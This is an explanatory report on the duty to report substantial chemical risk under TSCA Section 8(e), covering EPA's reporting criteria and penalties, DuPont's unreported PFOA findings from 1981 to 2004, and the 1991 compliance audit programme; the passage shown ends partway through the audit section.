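# The duty to report substantial risk under US chemicals law: Section 8(e), DuPont's PFOA data, and lessons for AI developers

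## What Section 8(e) requires and when a firm must report

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately when they learn that one of their chemicals may pose a substantial risk to people or the environment. Congress passed TSCA in 1976, and Section 8(e) took effect on 1 January 1977. The duty covers evidence of risk from a firm's own laboratories, medical checks and monitoring, even if no one has been harmed yet. In the best-known breach, the chemical company DuPont held data on PFOA, a persistent compound used to make Teflon, for up to twenty years without reporting it, and in 2005 agreed to a record administrative penalty. Legislators have recently begun to write reporting duties for companies that develop the most capable AI systems, and Section 8(e) offers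 almost fifty years of experience with this kind of duty.

Before TSCA, other federal laws dealt with pesticides, tobacco and nuclear materials, but nobody in government had general authority over the thousands of other substances that industry made and sold. TSCA was meant to fill that gap. The U.S. Senate's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), the House and Senate negotiators' report on the final bill, describes a law that would protect health and the environment by "requiring testing and necessary use restrictions on certain chemical substances". Under TSCA, EPA reviews new chemicals, can order manufacturers to test a chemical, and can restrict or ban one whose risks it finds unreasonable.

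To use those powers, EPA has to know which chemicals may be dangerous, and Congress had reason to doubt that firms would volunteer the information. It had heard testimony that companies had withheld cancer data on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, and on bis(chloromethyl) ether, a chemical intermediate that causes lung cancer. The policy statement now in force, EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), repeats the Senate Commerce Committee's concern about industry withholding information that "would have revealed hazards associated with these chemicals at a much earlier date". Section 8(e) therefore requires firms to report without waiting for EPA to ask for the information or even suspect that it exists.

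### The terms of the statute

Section 8(e) sets out the whole duty in one sentence, and almost every word of it has needed interpreting. Anyone who manufactures, imports, processes or distributes a chemical, and who obtains "information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, must "immediately inform" EPA's Administrator. The only exception is for a person with "actual knowledge" that the Administrator already has adequate information.

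The duty applies to those who deal commercially in the chemical. EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* states that there is no exemption for small businesses, small volumes, manufacture solely for export, or research and development. A laboratory that tests a chemical under contract has no duty to report because it does not make or sell the substance, but the client firm must report what the laboratory finds. Under EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991), a company that has stopped making a chemical need not report new risk information about it, although EPA encourages such companies to send a voluntary "For Your Information" notice.

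Individual officers and employees also have this duty if they are capable of appreciating what the information means. A company can relieve most of them of it by setting up an internal reporting procedure, publicising it to staff and following it. The procedure must specify what employees have to submit and to whom, and warn them of the federal penalties for failing to report. It must also require the company to tell each employee who submits information, promptly and in writing, what it did with the information. If the company decided not to report, the notice must mention the employee's right to report to EPA directly, which Section 23 of TSCA protects. The officers who run the reporting system remain personally liable even when such a procedure is in place.

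A firm "obtains" information when it first possesses it or knows of it. EPA also counts information that a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to possess or know. The company has the information as soon as any officer or employee capable of understanding its significance has it, so a study on a plant toxicologist's desk counts even if no executive has heard of it.

In *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a page of frequent questions, EPA tells firms that they need not search for information, make extraordinary efforts to acquire it or prepare a risk assessment. Section 8(e) does not require firms to run tests either; EPA orders testing under a different section of the act. But negligence and "intentional avoidance of information" are no excuse. A firm may therefore decline to commission a cancer study, but it cannot avoid reading the results of one it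 has commissioned. Cases between these two are less clear because the policy statement does not specify what a prudent manufacturer ought to know about its own product.

Section 8(e) requires firms to report "immediately", which EPA interpreted in 1978 as within 15 working days, or about three weeks. Since 2003, EPA has had to receive the notice within 30 calendar days of the firm obtaining the information. Companies had asked for more time, and EPA settled on the 30 days that federal paperwork rules normally set as the minimum for a written response, while noting that TSCA would have justified a shorter period. In an emergency such as a toxic spill, the firm must report by telephone as soon as it knows.

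### How a firm decides whether a risk is substantial

EPA asks that the evidence "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical". It does not require proof that the chemical is dangerous, and it expects the size of the risk to remain uncertain. Animal experiments, epidemiological studies and environmental monitoring all count, as do preliminary results from ongoing studies, where appropriate. Uncontrolled observations also count, such as a pattern of illness among workers, or even one case of cancer if the evidence strongly implicates a single chemical or a few. Weaker signs can be reportable in combination, and EPA gives the example of dizziness in a group of exposed workers together with early experimental results that show neurological dysfunction. Computer modelling alone is not reportable, though it may help a firm interpret its measurements.

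A firm with one alarming animal study may not wait for a second to confirm it. EPA allows firms to seek corroboration before reporting only for in vitro results, which come from cells or tissue outside a living animal. The firm also may not set the study aside by arguing that rats are a poor guide to people. EPA states that the decision to report should not depend on any judgement about the relevance of the findings to human risk. Weighing the study against the rest of the evidence comes after the firm has submitted the notice.

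Whether a risk is "substantial" depends on how serious the effect is and on how probable it is or whether it has already happened. The more serious the effect, the less exposure it takes to trigger a report. For cancer, birth defects, mutations, death, and serious or prolonged incapacitation, the chemical's presence in commerce is exposure enough, and EPA's 1991 guide extended this to chemicals still in research and development. Less serious effects are reportable only if there is also the potential for significant exposure, which a firm judges from production volume, persistence, typical uses and disposal methods.

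EPA gives numerical criteria for short-term poisoning. The usual measure is the LD50, the dose that kills half the test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For inhaled substances, it is the LC50, the concentration in air that kills half the animals. A lower figure means the substance is more toxic.

| Acute toxicity | LD50 by mouth | LD50 through the skin | LC50 by inhalation, 4 hours | What the firm does |
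|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | below 50 mg/kg | below 200 mg/kg | below 200 ppm | Reports without considering exposure |
| Moderate | 50–500 mg/kg | 200–2,000 mg/kg | 200–5,000 ppm | Weighs exposure, then decides |
| Slight | above 500 mg/kg | above 2,000 mg/kg | above 5,000 ppm | Need not report |

If a chemical's toxicity is already known, new information about exposure alone can also trigger the duty. Blood or urine measurements are reportable if they show exposure to a chemical with known serious toxic effects at a level EPA did not know about. Contamination of soil, air or water is reportable if it is widespread and previously unsuspected, the chemical is known to cause serious harm, and people or wildlife have been significantly exposed or probably will be. Levels at or below an official benchmark, such as a drinking-water limit, are not reportable. EPA also treats build-up in living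 tissue as reportable if fish concentrate the chemical to more than 5,000 times its level in the water within 30 days and there is potential for widespread exposure and any non-trivial adverse effect.

When deciding whether to report, a firm must not weigh the chemical's economic and social benefits or the cost of restricting it. In the 1991 guide, EPA warned firms not to confuse "substantial risk" with "unreasonable risk", the term that TSCA uses elsewhere. A notice does not commit EPA to any action, and a firm that sends one does not concede that its product should be banned.

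### When EPA already knows

A firm need not report what EPA already knows, but it must have "actual knowledge" that EPA knows it and cannot simply assume so. EPA interprets this phrase to exempt anything that a firm took entirely from EPA's own studies, other federal agencies' publications, scientific journals or American news coverage. News is exempt because someone who reads about another company's research does not have the underlying study, and the company that did the research should report it. Findings that go to EPA under another law within set time limits are also exempt. Reporting to a state government exempts a finding only if the state is running a programme under EPA's authority, since EPA might otherwise not hear of it in time.

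The exemption for corroborative information leaves more room for argument. A firm need not report a result that substantially duplicates or confirms a "well-recognized/well-established serious adverse effect" of the chemical. EPA's points of comparison are route of exposure, dose, species, strain, sex, time to onset, and the nature and severity of the effect. A firm need not report, for example, a new study that finds the same tumours at the same dose in the same strain of rat as before. If the study finds them at a much lower dose, or in animals that inhaled the chemical when earlier ones had swallowed it, the result is new on at least one of these points. None of this wording appears in the statute, and EPA's list does not settle how many differences make a result new. The chromium producer Elementis later used the exemption to successfully defend withholding a cancer study.

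### A rat study, worked through

Suppose a company has developed a new solvent and makes a few kilograms of it for its own product research, but has sold none. A contract laboratory is feeding the solvent to rats in a two-year study, and after twelve months pathologists examine forty of them. Nine of the twenty rats on the high dose have benign liver tumours, compared with one of the twenty that received no solvent. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons (p ≈ 0.008 on Fisher's exact test, two-sided).

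Section 8(e) applies to the company because EPA treats making a chemical for product research as commercial manufacture. The company obtains the information no later than when its toxicologist receives the interim results, say on 1 March. The tumours count even though they are benign, because benign tumours may turn malignant and can be dangerous in themselves. EPA wants to hear of any increase over the control animals that is either statistically or biologically significant. The finding therefore ranks with cancer among the most serious effects, for which the firm must presume exposure, even though only a dozen chemists have ever handled the solvent.

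Under EPA's guidance, the company must report on time even if the study has a year left to run, the rats swallowed far more solvent than any chemist could, the effect might be peculiar to rat livers, or the solvent would replace a more dangerous one. The company is free to make these points in its notice, and some of them may turn out to be right. A literature search finds nothing on the solvent, so EPA cannot already know about the effect, and the notice must reach the agency by 31 March. It should identify the chemical, summarise the effect and give the source of the data. If later results add to this information, the company has 30 days from receiving them to send a supplement.

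Small changes in the facts would change the answer. If the only finding were an oral LD50 of 600 mg/kg, the company would not have to report it. If published studies had already established that the solvent causes these tumours in this strain, by mouth and at this dose, the new result would only corroborate them and would not have to be reported. If those earlier studies had used mice, the company would have a weaker case for not reporting, because species is one of the points of comparison.

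EPA took enforcement action in a similar case in the late 1980s. According to *Revamping TSCA Section 8(e)* (Berger and Estreicher, 2026), a briefing by two lawyers who advise chemical companies, the agency pursued a firm for not reporting a rodent study in which the chemical had caused benign tumours, and the action "sent shock waves through industry". In February 1991, EPA offered reduced penalties to firms that searched their files for similar studies and submitted them.

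### The guidance and its revisions

These thresholds come from EPA guidance, as Section 8(e) took effect without an implementing regulation. After public comment, EPA published its interpretation in a policy statement on 16 March 1978. The June 1991 guide developed from hypothetical cases that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, had submitted to EPA. It added answers to common questions and numerical cut-offs for lethality. That same month, EPA suspended its 1978 criteria for environmental contamination because companies had questioned what they meant, and it did not settle on a full replacement until June 2003. Firms that commented on a 1993 draft asked for "bright lines" and a decision tree. They got the benchmark levels, the longer deadline and a wider set of exemptions, along with an assurance that contamination data already in their files would stay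 exempt unless new information gave them reason to re-examine it.

Only the statute is binding, so a firm may depart from EPA's guidance if it can defend its own reading of Section 8(e). EPA may revise the guidance without notice and does not treat it as decisive when answering a firm's written question. In 2025 3M, a large chemical manufacturer, asked the agency for regulations, saying that many aspects of the guidance were ambiguous and that the contamination criteria in particular called for judgements "upon which reasonable minds can differ". EPA's *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal* agreed that the guidance was due for an update and promised a single consolidated draft for comment in 2026, but declined for now to make rules.

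3M's complaint is persuasive for contamination, because a firm has to judge how widespread, unsuspected and hazardous the substance is and how likely it is to reach people, and then combine those judgments. It is much less persuasive for a case like the rat study, on which EPA's position has been clear since at least 1991. The revision should also cover newer test methods that replace animals, on which the current guidance gives firms little help. In May 2026 Berger and Estreicher still described the draft as forthcoming, and Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026) reported that lawyers saw a chance to get the ambiguities resolved.

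### Penalties

Section 15 of TSCA makes it unlawful not to submit information that Section 8(e) requires, and Section 16 sets the penalties. In 2016 Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $37,500 per violation, before inflation, and each day of delay counts as a separate violation. EPA's inflation adjustment of January 2025 raised the maximum to $49,772 a day. At that rate, a firm that reported one study a year late would face a maximum of about $18 million, although EPA must consider factors such as the gravity of the violation, the firm's culpability and its ability to pay.

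Criminal liability requires a knowing or willful violation. The maximum penalty is a fine of $50,000 a day, a year in prison, or both. The 2016 amendments added a more serious offence for people who know that their violation places someone in imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury, with up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, or up to $1 million for an organisation. Under Section 17, the government can also ask a court to order a firm to hand over the information.

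### How many notices firms send

The best recent figures on Section 8(e) notices are in EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request* (2026), a filing that federal agencies must make to justify the paperwork they impose. EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, including those submitted under the 1991 offer. From 2022 to 2024 it received an average of 552 a year from about 35 firms, or roughly sixteen from each. EPA had assumed 343 a year in its previous filing, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), which does not explain the increase.

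EPA estimates that each notice takes about 50 hours, with 45 for managers to review and evaluate the data, four for staff training and one for record-keeping. That comes to $5,081 for an electronic notice and about $2.8 million a year for all firms together, a very small sum for the chemical industry. The true cost must be somewhat higher, because EPA counts only the notices it receives and leaves out the time firms spend on results they decide not to report. Nearly all the notices come from large and medium-sized companies. EPA says this is mainly because larger firms tend to be the ones that can afford the toxicity tests that produce most reportable findings.

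## What DuPont found about PFOA and did not report, 1981–2004

PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) is a synthetic chemical that repels water and withstands great heat. DuPont's staff usually called it C8, after the eight carbon atoms in each molecule. From 1951 DuPont used it to make Teflon at Washington Works, a plant on the Ohio River near Parkersburg, West Virginia. 3M supplied the PFOA until the early 2000s, when DuPont began to make its own. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds (about 770 tonnes) of it. Some went into the river, some leached from landfills into wells, and some left through the smokestacks. These figures come from *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026), which uses documents from lawsuits to reconstruct what DuPont's executives knew.

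PFOA does not break down in the environment, and the human body gets rid of it very slowly. In its memo on the 2005 settlement, EPA put the half-life in people at about 4.37 years, so roughly a fifth of a dose would remain after ten years. PFOA does not occur in nature, but by the time of the settlement the average American had about 5 parts per billion (ppb) in their blood.

Well before 1981, DuPont had evidence that PFOA was toxic. According to Shapira and Zingales, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found by the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1970 the company's scientists rated it highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. By the end of the 1970s DuPont also knew that PFOA accumulated in blood.

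### The rat study and the pregnant workers

On 20 March 1981, 3M sent EPA a notice under Section 8(e) after it fed PFOA to pregnant rats and found eye defects in the fetuses. 3M told DuPont the same day. The fullest account of what followed is *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting For PFOA* (Bilott, 2003), a letter to EPA from Robert Bilott, the lawyer for residents whose drinking water contained PFOA. Bilott was arguing against DuPont, but he worked from nearly a million pages of the company's files and attached the documents he relied on.

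3M had designed the study only to find the highest dose to use in a fuller study. A birth-defects specialist and a pathologist from Haskell Laboratory, DuPont's toxicology centre, visited 3M on 27 March to examine the results. They concluded that the study was valid and that PFOA had caused the eye changes, as DuPont (1981) recorded in an internal memo of 1 April. The memo went to the medical director, the plant and managers in several departments. DuPont had already announced on 31 March that it would remove all women from jobs where they might come into contact with PFOA.

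About fifty women at the plant held such jobs. On 25 March the company's medical director, Bruce Karrh, had noted that three of them were pregnant and two more probably were. In April a DuPont epidemiologist, William Fayerweather, proposed a study of whether PFOA exposure affected pregnancies. It would cover female workers and the wives of male workers, in case men carried the chemical home. Karrh approved a questionnaire on pregnancies and illnesses, and the company began testing women's blood.

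Haskell sent Younger Power, the doctor in charge at Washington Works, results for 48 women on 14 May and 13 more on 19 May. Of these 61 women, 23 had more than 400 ppb of PFOA in their blood. At the time, DuPont would not make women leave their jobs if their blood had less than 400 ppb of organic fluorides. The 19 May results also included a baby's umbilical cord blood, which had 55 ppb of PFOA. The mother's blood had 70 ppb. EPA later called this the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta.

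By 26 May DuPont had put the blood levels of eight women into a chart headed "Births and Pregnancies". Two of their children had reported birth defects. More samples from babies arrived in July and October. The table lists the four cases Bilott traced through the files, using his letters for the workers.

| Worker | PFOA in mother's blood | PFOA in child's blood | Condition of child |
|---|---|---|---|
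| W | 48 ppb | 12 ppb, from the infant some months after birth | One nostril and an eye defect |
| X | 2,500 ppb | No result | Unconfirmed eye and tear-duct defect; child over two years old |
| Y | 70 ppb | 55 ppb, from cord blood | Normal |
| Z | 1,000 ppb | 430 ppb, from cord blood | Not given |

The pregnancy study did not go ahead. On 22 July H. E. Serenbetz, a manager on the business side, told the medical staff that all work on it was on hold. Bilott found no stated reason. Blood testing continued across the company. The exhibit list from the later court case, which EPA (2016) has put online, includes results that Haskell sent in 1981 to doctors at DuPont sites in Ohio, New York, Ontario, Belgium and the Netherlands.

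DuPont told its workers part of what it knew. On 9 April it prepared a statement saying that two women who had worked in the area had children with reported defects, and that the company did not know whether PFOA was responsible. In December it told staff that PFOA did not seem to have caused the eye changes in rats after all. Two women at the plant then had questions their managers could not answer. One, whose child had defects around the eye, wanted to read the animal studies herself. The other, whose child had about 400 ppb of PFOA in its blood, asked what level was safe.

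### The rat result reversed

By then both companies had run larger studies, and neither had found eye defects. DuPont's *C-8 (FC-143) Employee Communication* (1982) attributed the original finding to how 3M had prepared the fetal eye tissue for the microscope. A 3M toxicologist who later reviewed the files agreed, calling the lens defect a "sectioning artifact" (damage from cutting the tissue) in *FC 95 and 143 Teratology* (Case, 1998). This explanation is probably right, even though both companies stood to benefit from it, because later studies at other laboratories did not find the defect either.

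Scientists from 3M and DuPont presented the new results to EPA on 12 March 1982. According to a DuPont memo on the meeting, quoted by Bilott, some EPA staff found it hard to see how "highly positive findings with good dose-response relationship" could turn out to be negative. EPA had no procedure for withdrawing a notice, so it put the new studies in the same file as the old one. DuPont allowed women to return to the Teflon area.

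Four days after the meeting, DuPont wrote to EPA that PFOA crosses the placenta in rats. DuPont had known for ten months that PFOA also crosses the placenta in women, but did not say so. EPA found out in March 2001, when Bilott sent it the documents.

### What the 1981 data could and could not prove

The probability of seeing two or more children with defects in eight births by chance depends heavily on which defects are counted. Fayerweather had calculated that two eye malformations in ten births would be significantly more than a national rate of 2 in 1,000. At that rate, chance would produce two or more cases in eight births about once in 9,000 times. If the right comparison is with birth defects of every kind, at a rate of, say, 3 in 100, chance would produce two or more about once in 45 times.

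The number of births is also uncertain. The chart covers eight women, but Shapira and Zingales count seven babies, and the Environmental Working Group (EWG), an advocacy organisation that petitioned EPA over the case, counts five births. One of the two defects was unconfirmed. Worker W, whose child had the other defect, had less PFOA in her blood than worker Y, whose baby was healthy. Worker X had the highest level of the four, but DuPont measured it more than two years after her child's birth, so it is weak evidence of her exposure during pregnancy. DuPont was looking for eye defects because of a rat study that later proved wrong. This evidence was not enough to conclude that PFOA had harmed either child.

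The cord blood is firmer evidence, but it shows only that PFOA passed from a mother to her fetus, not that the fetus was harmed. Experts for the two sides disputed its value in written statements in 2004 and 2005, for the case EPA brought against DuPont. Jonathan Borak, a physician retained by DuPont, said that a reasonably knowledgeable toxicologist would have expected PFOA to cross the human placenta, and that one cord-blood result contained no information about its hazards. DuPont added that a single sample could not show how fast PFOA moved. David Gray, a toxicologist retained by EPA, answered that PFOA is a large, electrically charged molecule and that its ready passage into the fetus would have been a surprise. Oscar Hernandez, the head of EPA's risk assessment division, said that human data remove some of the guesswork in applying animal results to people.

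Borak was right that one sample cannot establish a rate, but by October 1981 DuPont also had a cord-blood result from worker Z and a blood result from worker W's infant. The children's PFOA levels were 79% (Y), 43% (Z) and 25% (W) of their mothers' levels. Three figures that vary this much still do not establish a rate, but they make it very unlikely that the first result was a laboratory error, and they would have given EPA good reason to order a proper study.

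DuPont said it had no legal obligation to report the pregnant workers' blood levels, as India Environment Portal's *In Court* (2004) noted when the case began. It mainly argued that EPA already had similar data from animals, so the human sample was "merely confirmatory" and did not establish a substantial risk. The dates undermine this argument. Under the 15-working-day deadline then in force, a notice on the May cord blood was due by about 10 June 1981, but DuPont did not send EPA its rat placenta finding until March 1982, so EPA did not yet have a rat result from DuPont that the human data could confirm.

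The later reversal of the rat study does not excuse DuPont's failure to report either. In June 1981 DuPont's own scientists still believed that PFOA damaged the eyes of unborn rats. The company had just learned that PFOA reached unborn children, and it knew that two workers' children had eye defects. None of these findings was proof, but together they clearly warranted a notice. EPA sensibly based its case on the cord blood rather than the birth defects, because the evidence on the defects was much weaker.

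### PFOA in the tap water

In November 1982 Karrh recommended that Washington Works reduce exposure to PFOA. He wrote that DuPont knew little about the long-term effects of low doses, and that emissions had "great potential" to reach people living nearby. By early 1984 the company was collecting tap water from employees' homes and public places. In March it found up to 1.5 ppb of PFOA in the water of Lubeck, West Virginia, whose public wells lay beside the plant, and 0.6 to 0.8 ppb across the river in Little Hocking, Ohio.

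Executives met at DuPont's headquarters that May to decide what to do. Nine heads of business units attended, along with the chief toxicologist and other scientific and legal staff. Shapira and Zingales, who rely on a memo of the meeting and on a later book by Bilott, describe three options:

- stop using PFOA;
- keep using it and invest in equipment to reduce emissions;
- keep using it without that investment.

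The executives understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but feared that stopping would endanger a very profitable business. They chose to continue without the investment. DuPont then more than doubled its production of PFOA.

In the memo, J. A. Schmid recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". According to Shapira and Zingales, the memo left out key facts about the chemical. It contains assurances that workers' exposure was within company limits, but nothing about what level would be safe for the public. They accept that the documents do not clearly show a conscious decision to harm anyone, and that the executives faced real uncertainty about how harmful PFOA was. They argue that DuPont chose not to reduce that uncertainty, and ask whether the choice was profitable. For Section 8(e), the important point is that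 a finding about the public's drinking water had reached the top of the company, and nobody sent it to EPA.

The 1984 water results were less clearly reportable than the cord blood results. At the time, neither DuPont nor EPA had a guideline for PFOA in drinking water. In June 1987, after a further test at Lubeck, a plant manager asked Haskell for an acceptable level. Gerald Kennedy, a toxicologist at Haskell, suggested 5 ppb but cautioned that this figure did not allow for people drinking the water at all hours. DuPont's exposure committee settled on 1 ppb in June 1991. The table, drawn mainly from Bilott, compares the water results with the levels DuPont considered acceptable.

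| Date | PFOA in Lubeck's water | DuPont's acceptable level for drinking water |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Up to 1.5 ppb | None |
| June 1987 | 1.9 ppb | 5 ppb, suggested by Kennedy |
| April 1991 | About 2.7 ppb | Under review |
| June 1991 | 2.4 ppb, in a new well field 2.7 miles from the plant | 1 ppb |
| August 1991 | 3.9 ppb, from a home tap | 1 ppb |

The 1 ppb guideline was cautious. DuPont meant it to protect everyone, including infants, pregnant women and the sick, from any effect of continuous exposure, and assumed that people would take in four times as much PFOA from air as from water. Water above the guideline was therefore not necessarily harmful, but from June 1991 DuPont knew that the public was drinking water with more PFOA than its own committee considered safe. DuPont later said that the June figure was provisional and that it adopted the guideline only in February 1992.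 By then it also had test results from November 1991, which were again above 1 ppb.

In June 1991, DuPont staff reviewed the water data collected since 1984 to decide whether Section 8(e) required a report, and concluded that it did not. That same month, EPA suspended its contamination criteria, which later gave DuPont its best legal defence.

In February 1990, DuPont had sent EPA a plan for investigating waste at the site that mentioned PFOA in the Lubeck wells. EPA rejected the plan as deficient, and DuPont removed the statement about the wells from the new version it submitted in December. In 2004, DuPont cited the first version as evidence that EPA had known all along. EPA's staff could have asked about the wells in 1990, but a sentence in a rejected plan, sent under waste law, is a poor substitute for a notice that gives the measurements and explains why they matter.

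DuPont argued that overwhelming evidence showed no risk at 3.9 ppb or below. It pointed to a panel of state and federal scientists that had set a screening level of 150 ppb for the area in 2002. According to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, the agency later cut the level at which DuPont had to provide clean water to 0.5 ppb in 2006, 0.4 ppb in 2009 and 0.07 ppb in 2017. The PFOA concentration in the August 1991 tap water was about 56 times the 2017 level.

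### The request of 1997 and the results of 2004

On 5 May 1997, after PFOA had turned up in wells on the plant's site, EPA used the plant's hazardous-waste permit to ask DuPont to "provide known toxicological information" about the chemical. DuPont replied a month later with an attachment entitled "Toxicological Information on C-8", which did not include the human blood results of 1981.

DuPont defended the omission by saying that cord-blood levels were not toxicological information, that EPA had not asked for "all" such information, and that it had answered voluntarily because PFOA was not legally a hazardous waste. The first reason is the argument Borak made about the cord blood, and it is at least debatable. The other two are weak, because a reader at EPA would have assumed from the document's title that it was complete, and DuPont did not say that it had left anything out.

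That summer DuPont also obtained three studies in which rats had inhaled sprays of perfluorinated chemicals, two on 11 July and one on 29 August. EPA first saw them when DuPont sent it 41 boxes of documents in December 2004 and January 2005, during settlement talks. EPA already had most of the contents, but it decided that DuPont should have submitted these three studies in 1997. Each study tested a different chemical. DuPont claimed the chemicals' names as confidential business information, and EPA did not give the results in its settlement memo, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the findings were. EPA acknowledged questions about how clear its guidance on inhalation had been.

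The last data were blood results from twelve people who lived near the plant, which DuPont received between 29 July and 5 August 2004. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 ppb, or about 3 to 26 times the national average. EPA had filed its first complaint against DuPont only weeks earlier, for not reporting the 1981 and 1991 data, but DuPont still missed the 30-day deadline for reporting the new results. According to EWG, EPA received them on 15 September from a law firm that represented the residents.

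On 20 December DuPont gave EPA results for ten more people, who reportedly drank from private wells near landfills where the company had disposed of PFOA. EPA dated these tests to 2002 but charged DuPont with less than three months' delay. It treated the first set of results as ten days late. Both delays were much shorter than the twenty years for the cord blood results. The results were reportable because they showed that PFOA was accumulating in local residents at levels far above normal, even though twelve volunteers cannot represent a whole district.

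### How far public knowledge lagged behind

In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) tried to measure how far DuPont and 3M were ahead of everyone else in their knowledge of the chemicals' toxicity. They read all 39 documents in a collection at the University of California, San Francisco. Bilott had obtained the documents, which date from 1961 to 2006, through lawsuits. To compare them with the published literature, the researchers searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers from 1940 to 2002 on the toxicity of PFOA, Teflon and related chemicals. They found 595, only 66 of them from before 1980. They also sorted the documents by six strategies that earlier researchers had seen in the tobacco, drug and other industries, such as funding favourable studies or suppressing unfavourable ones.

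They concluded that the companies had several studies showing harmful effects at least 21 years before similar findings became public. Elsewhere they give the lag as forty years, counting from the 1970 statement that PFOA was highly toxic when inhaled. They found that the companies' main strategy was to suppress unfavourable research, and that the companies exerted influence "more by the production of silence than by the manufacture of doubt".

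One of their examples shows how a firm can dismiss a finding without hiding any documents. In 1978 Power found that workers near Teflon production were almost four times as likely as workers elsewhere to have raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage. DuPont sent the samples to two outside laboratories, which defined the normal range differently, and adopted the more permissive range. It then reported internally that there was no conclusive evidence of a health problem. The choice may have been defensible, since the group was small and most of the readings were borderline. But the duty to report depends on what a firm believes its data show, and a firm that makes such a choice can conclude that there is no risk before anyone considers filing a notice.

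Gaber and colleagues acknowledge that they had few documents, but the study has other limits. Lawyers suing DuPont had gathered the collection, so it probably contains more damaging material than a random sample of the files would. Gaber and colleagues count the 1981 eye defects as research that industry suppressed, although 3M had reported them to EPA at once and both companies later concluded that they were an error. They also write that DuPont did not tell workers about the birth defects, which the statement of April 1981 contradicts. A firm may also leave a finding unpublished without breaking Section 8(e), as with the findings of 1961 and 1970, which came before the law existed. The exact length of the lag is therefore open to dispute. The broad result is more secure, because the internal documents are dated and so little was published before 1980.

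### What is now known about PFOA

The best evidence on how PFOA affects people came from the C8 Science Panel, an independent group of scientists. DuPont agreed to pay for the panel to study the community when it settled a class action by local residents in 2004. By 2012 the panel had found a "probable link" between PFOA and six diseases: high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, testicular cancer, kidney cancer and high blood pressure in pregnancy. A probable link meant that a connection was more likely than not among the residents. According to Shapira and Zingales, some 3,500 of the roughly 70,000 people who had drunk the water had been diagnosed with one of these diseases by 2012, though many of them would have fallen ill anyway.

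The panel's list does not include birth defects, and later evidence has not supported the fear that led DuPont to move women out of the Teflon area in 1981. The diseases the panel identified were not the ones the early data had suggested, with the partial exception of testicular cancer. Gaber and colleagues found that DuPont's laboratory had linked PFOA to testicular tumours in rats by 1990. DuPont's early findings therefore did not reliably predict which diseases PFOA would cause, but they correctly indicated that it was toxic, stayed in the body and was reaching people outside the plant.

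DuPont stopped using PFOA by 2013. Later research has also linked the chemical to weaker immune responses, including to vaccines, and to reduced growth before birth. In 2023 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans, its highest category. It based this on cancer in laboratory animals and strong evidence of cancer-related biological changes in exposed people, but considered the direct evidence of cancer in people limited. EPA rates PFOA as likely to be carcinogenic to humans. In 2024 it set a national drinking water limit of 4 parts per trillion. DuPont had measured almost a thousand times that level at a Lubeck tap in August 1991.

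## The 1991 audit programme that offered reduced penalties for unreported studies

In 1991 EPA offered chemical companies small, fixed penalties under its Compliance Audit Program if they searched their records and sent in the studies they should already have reported. About 125 companies, including DuPont, joined and sent in thousands of studies.

### Why EPA made the offer

EPA had learned from recent enforcement cases why companies had not reported studies. The companies knew about the results but did their own risk assessments, weighed the alarming study against everything else they knew about the chemical, and decided that it did not matter much. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the 1 February notice announcing the offer, gave examples of reasoning the agency would not accept, such as dismissing birth defects in test animals on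 the grounds that the dose had also poisoned the mothers.

Companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of Section 8(e), making them liable for old decisions that had seemed sound at the time. They also said EPA's penalties were so high that they deterred firms from reviewing past studies.

EPA denied that it had changed its interpretation, but it had not explained it well. It had issued answers to common questions about toxicology results in July 1989, twelve years after the duty took effect. Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson, who practised environmental law at a large Washington firm, wrote in *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) that those answers settled some questions and raised many others. They traced the programme to a realisation that EPA and industry "had not shared a common understanding" of what was reportable.

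The complaint about penalties was strong. The maximum was then $25,000 for each day of delay, so a study reported one year late could in theory cost a firm about $9.1 million, and one reported ten years late about $91 million. A toxicologist who found an old study could therefore greatly harm the company by reporting it.

### The terms

Under the February notice, a company had to sign an agreement with EPA by 2 May 1991 and finish its search by 29 October. It would judge each study against EPA's 1978 policy statement, send in those that were reportable and keep the rest. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million. Even the higher penalty was less than the maximum fine for one day's delay.

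The company had to send each study with a cover letter that identified the chemical and summarised the harmful effect. At the end, a senior official had to certify that the audit was complete and provide a final report listing every study the company had submitted. The company did not have to list the studies it had examined and decided not to submit.

In return, EPA gave up all its civil and administrative claims under Section 8(e) over the studies on the list, but it made no promise about criminal charges. It kept the right to seek ordinary penalties for any study a company had wrongly left out. It also warned companies that stayed out of the programme that it would actively pursue violations. A company that had submitted a study late, before the programme began, got no protection for that study.

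Under the original agreement, every study a company submitted was an admitted violation, and each would count as a separate prior offence if the company broke Section 8(e) again. After companies objected, EPA softened both terms in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification*, published in April 1991. Companies would neither admit nor deny a violation, and all of a company's submissions together would count as one prior offence. EPA also promised a reporting guide, which it published in June.

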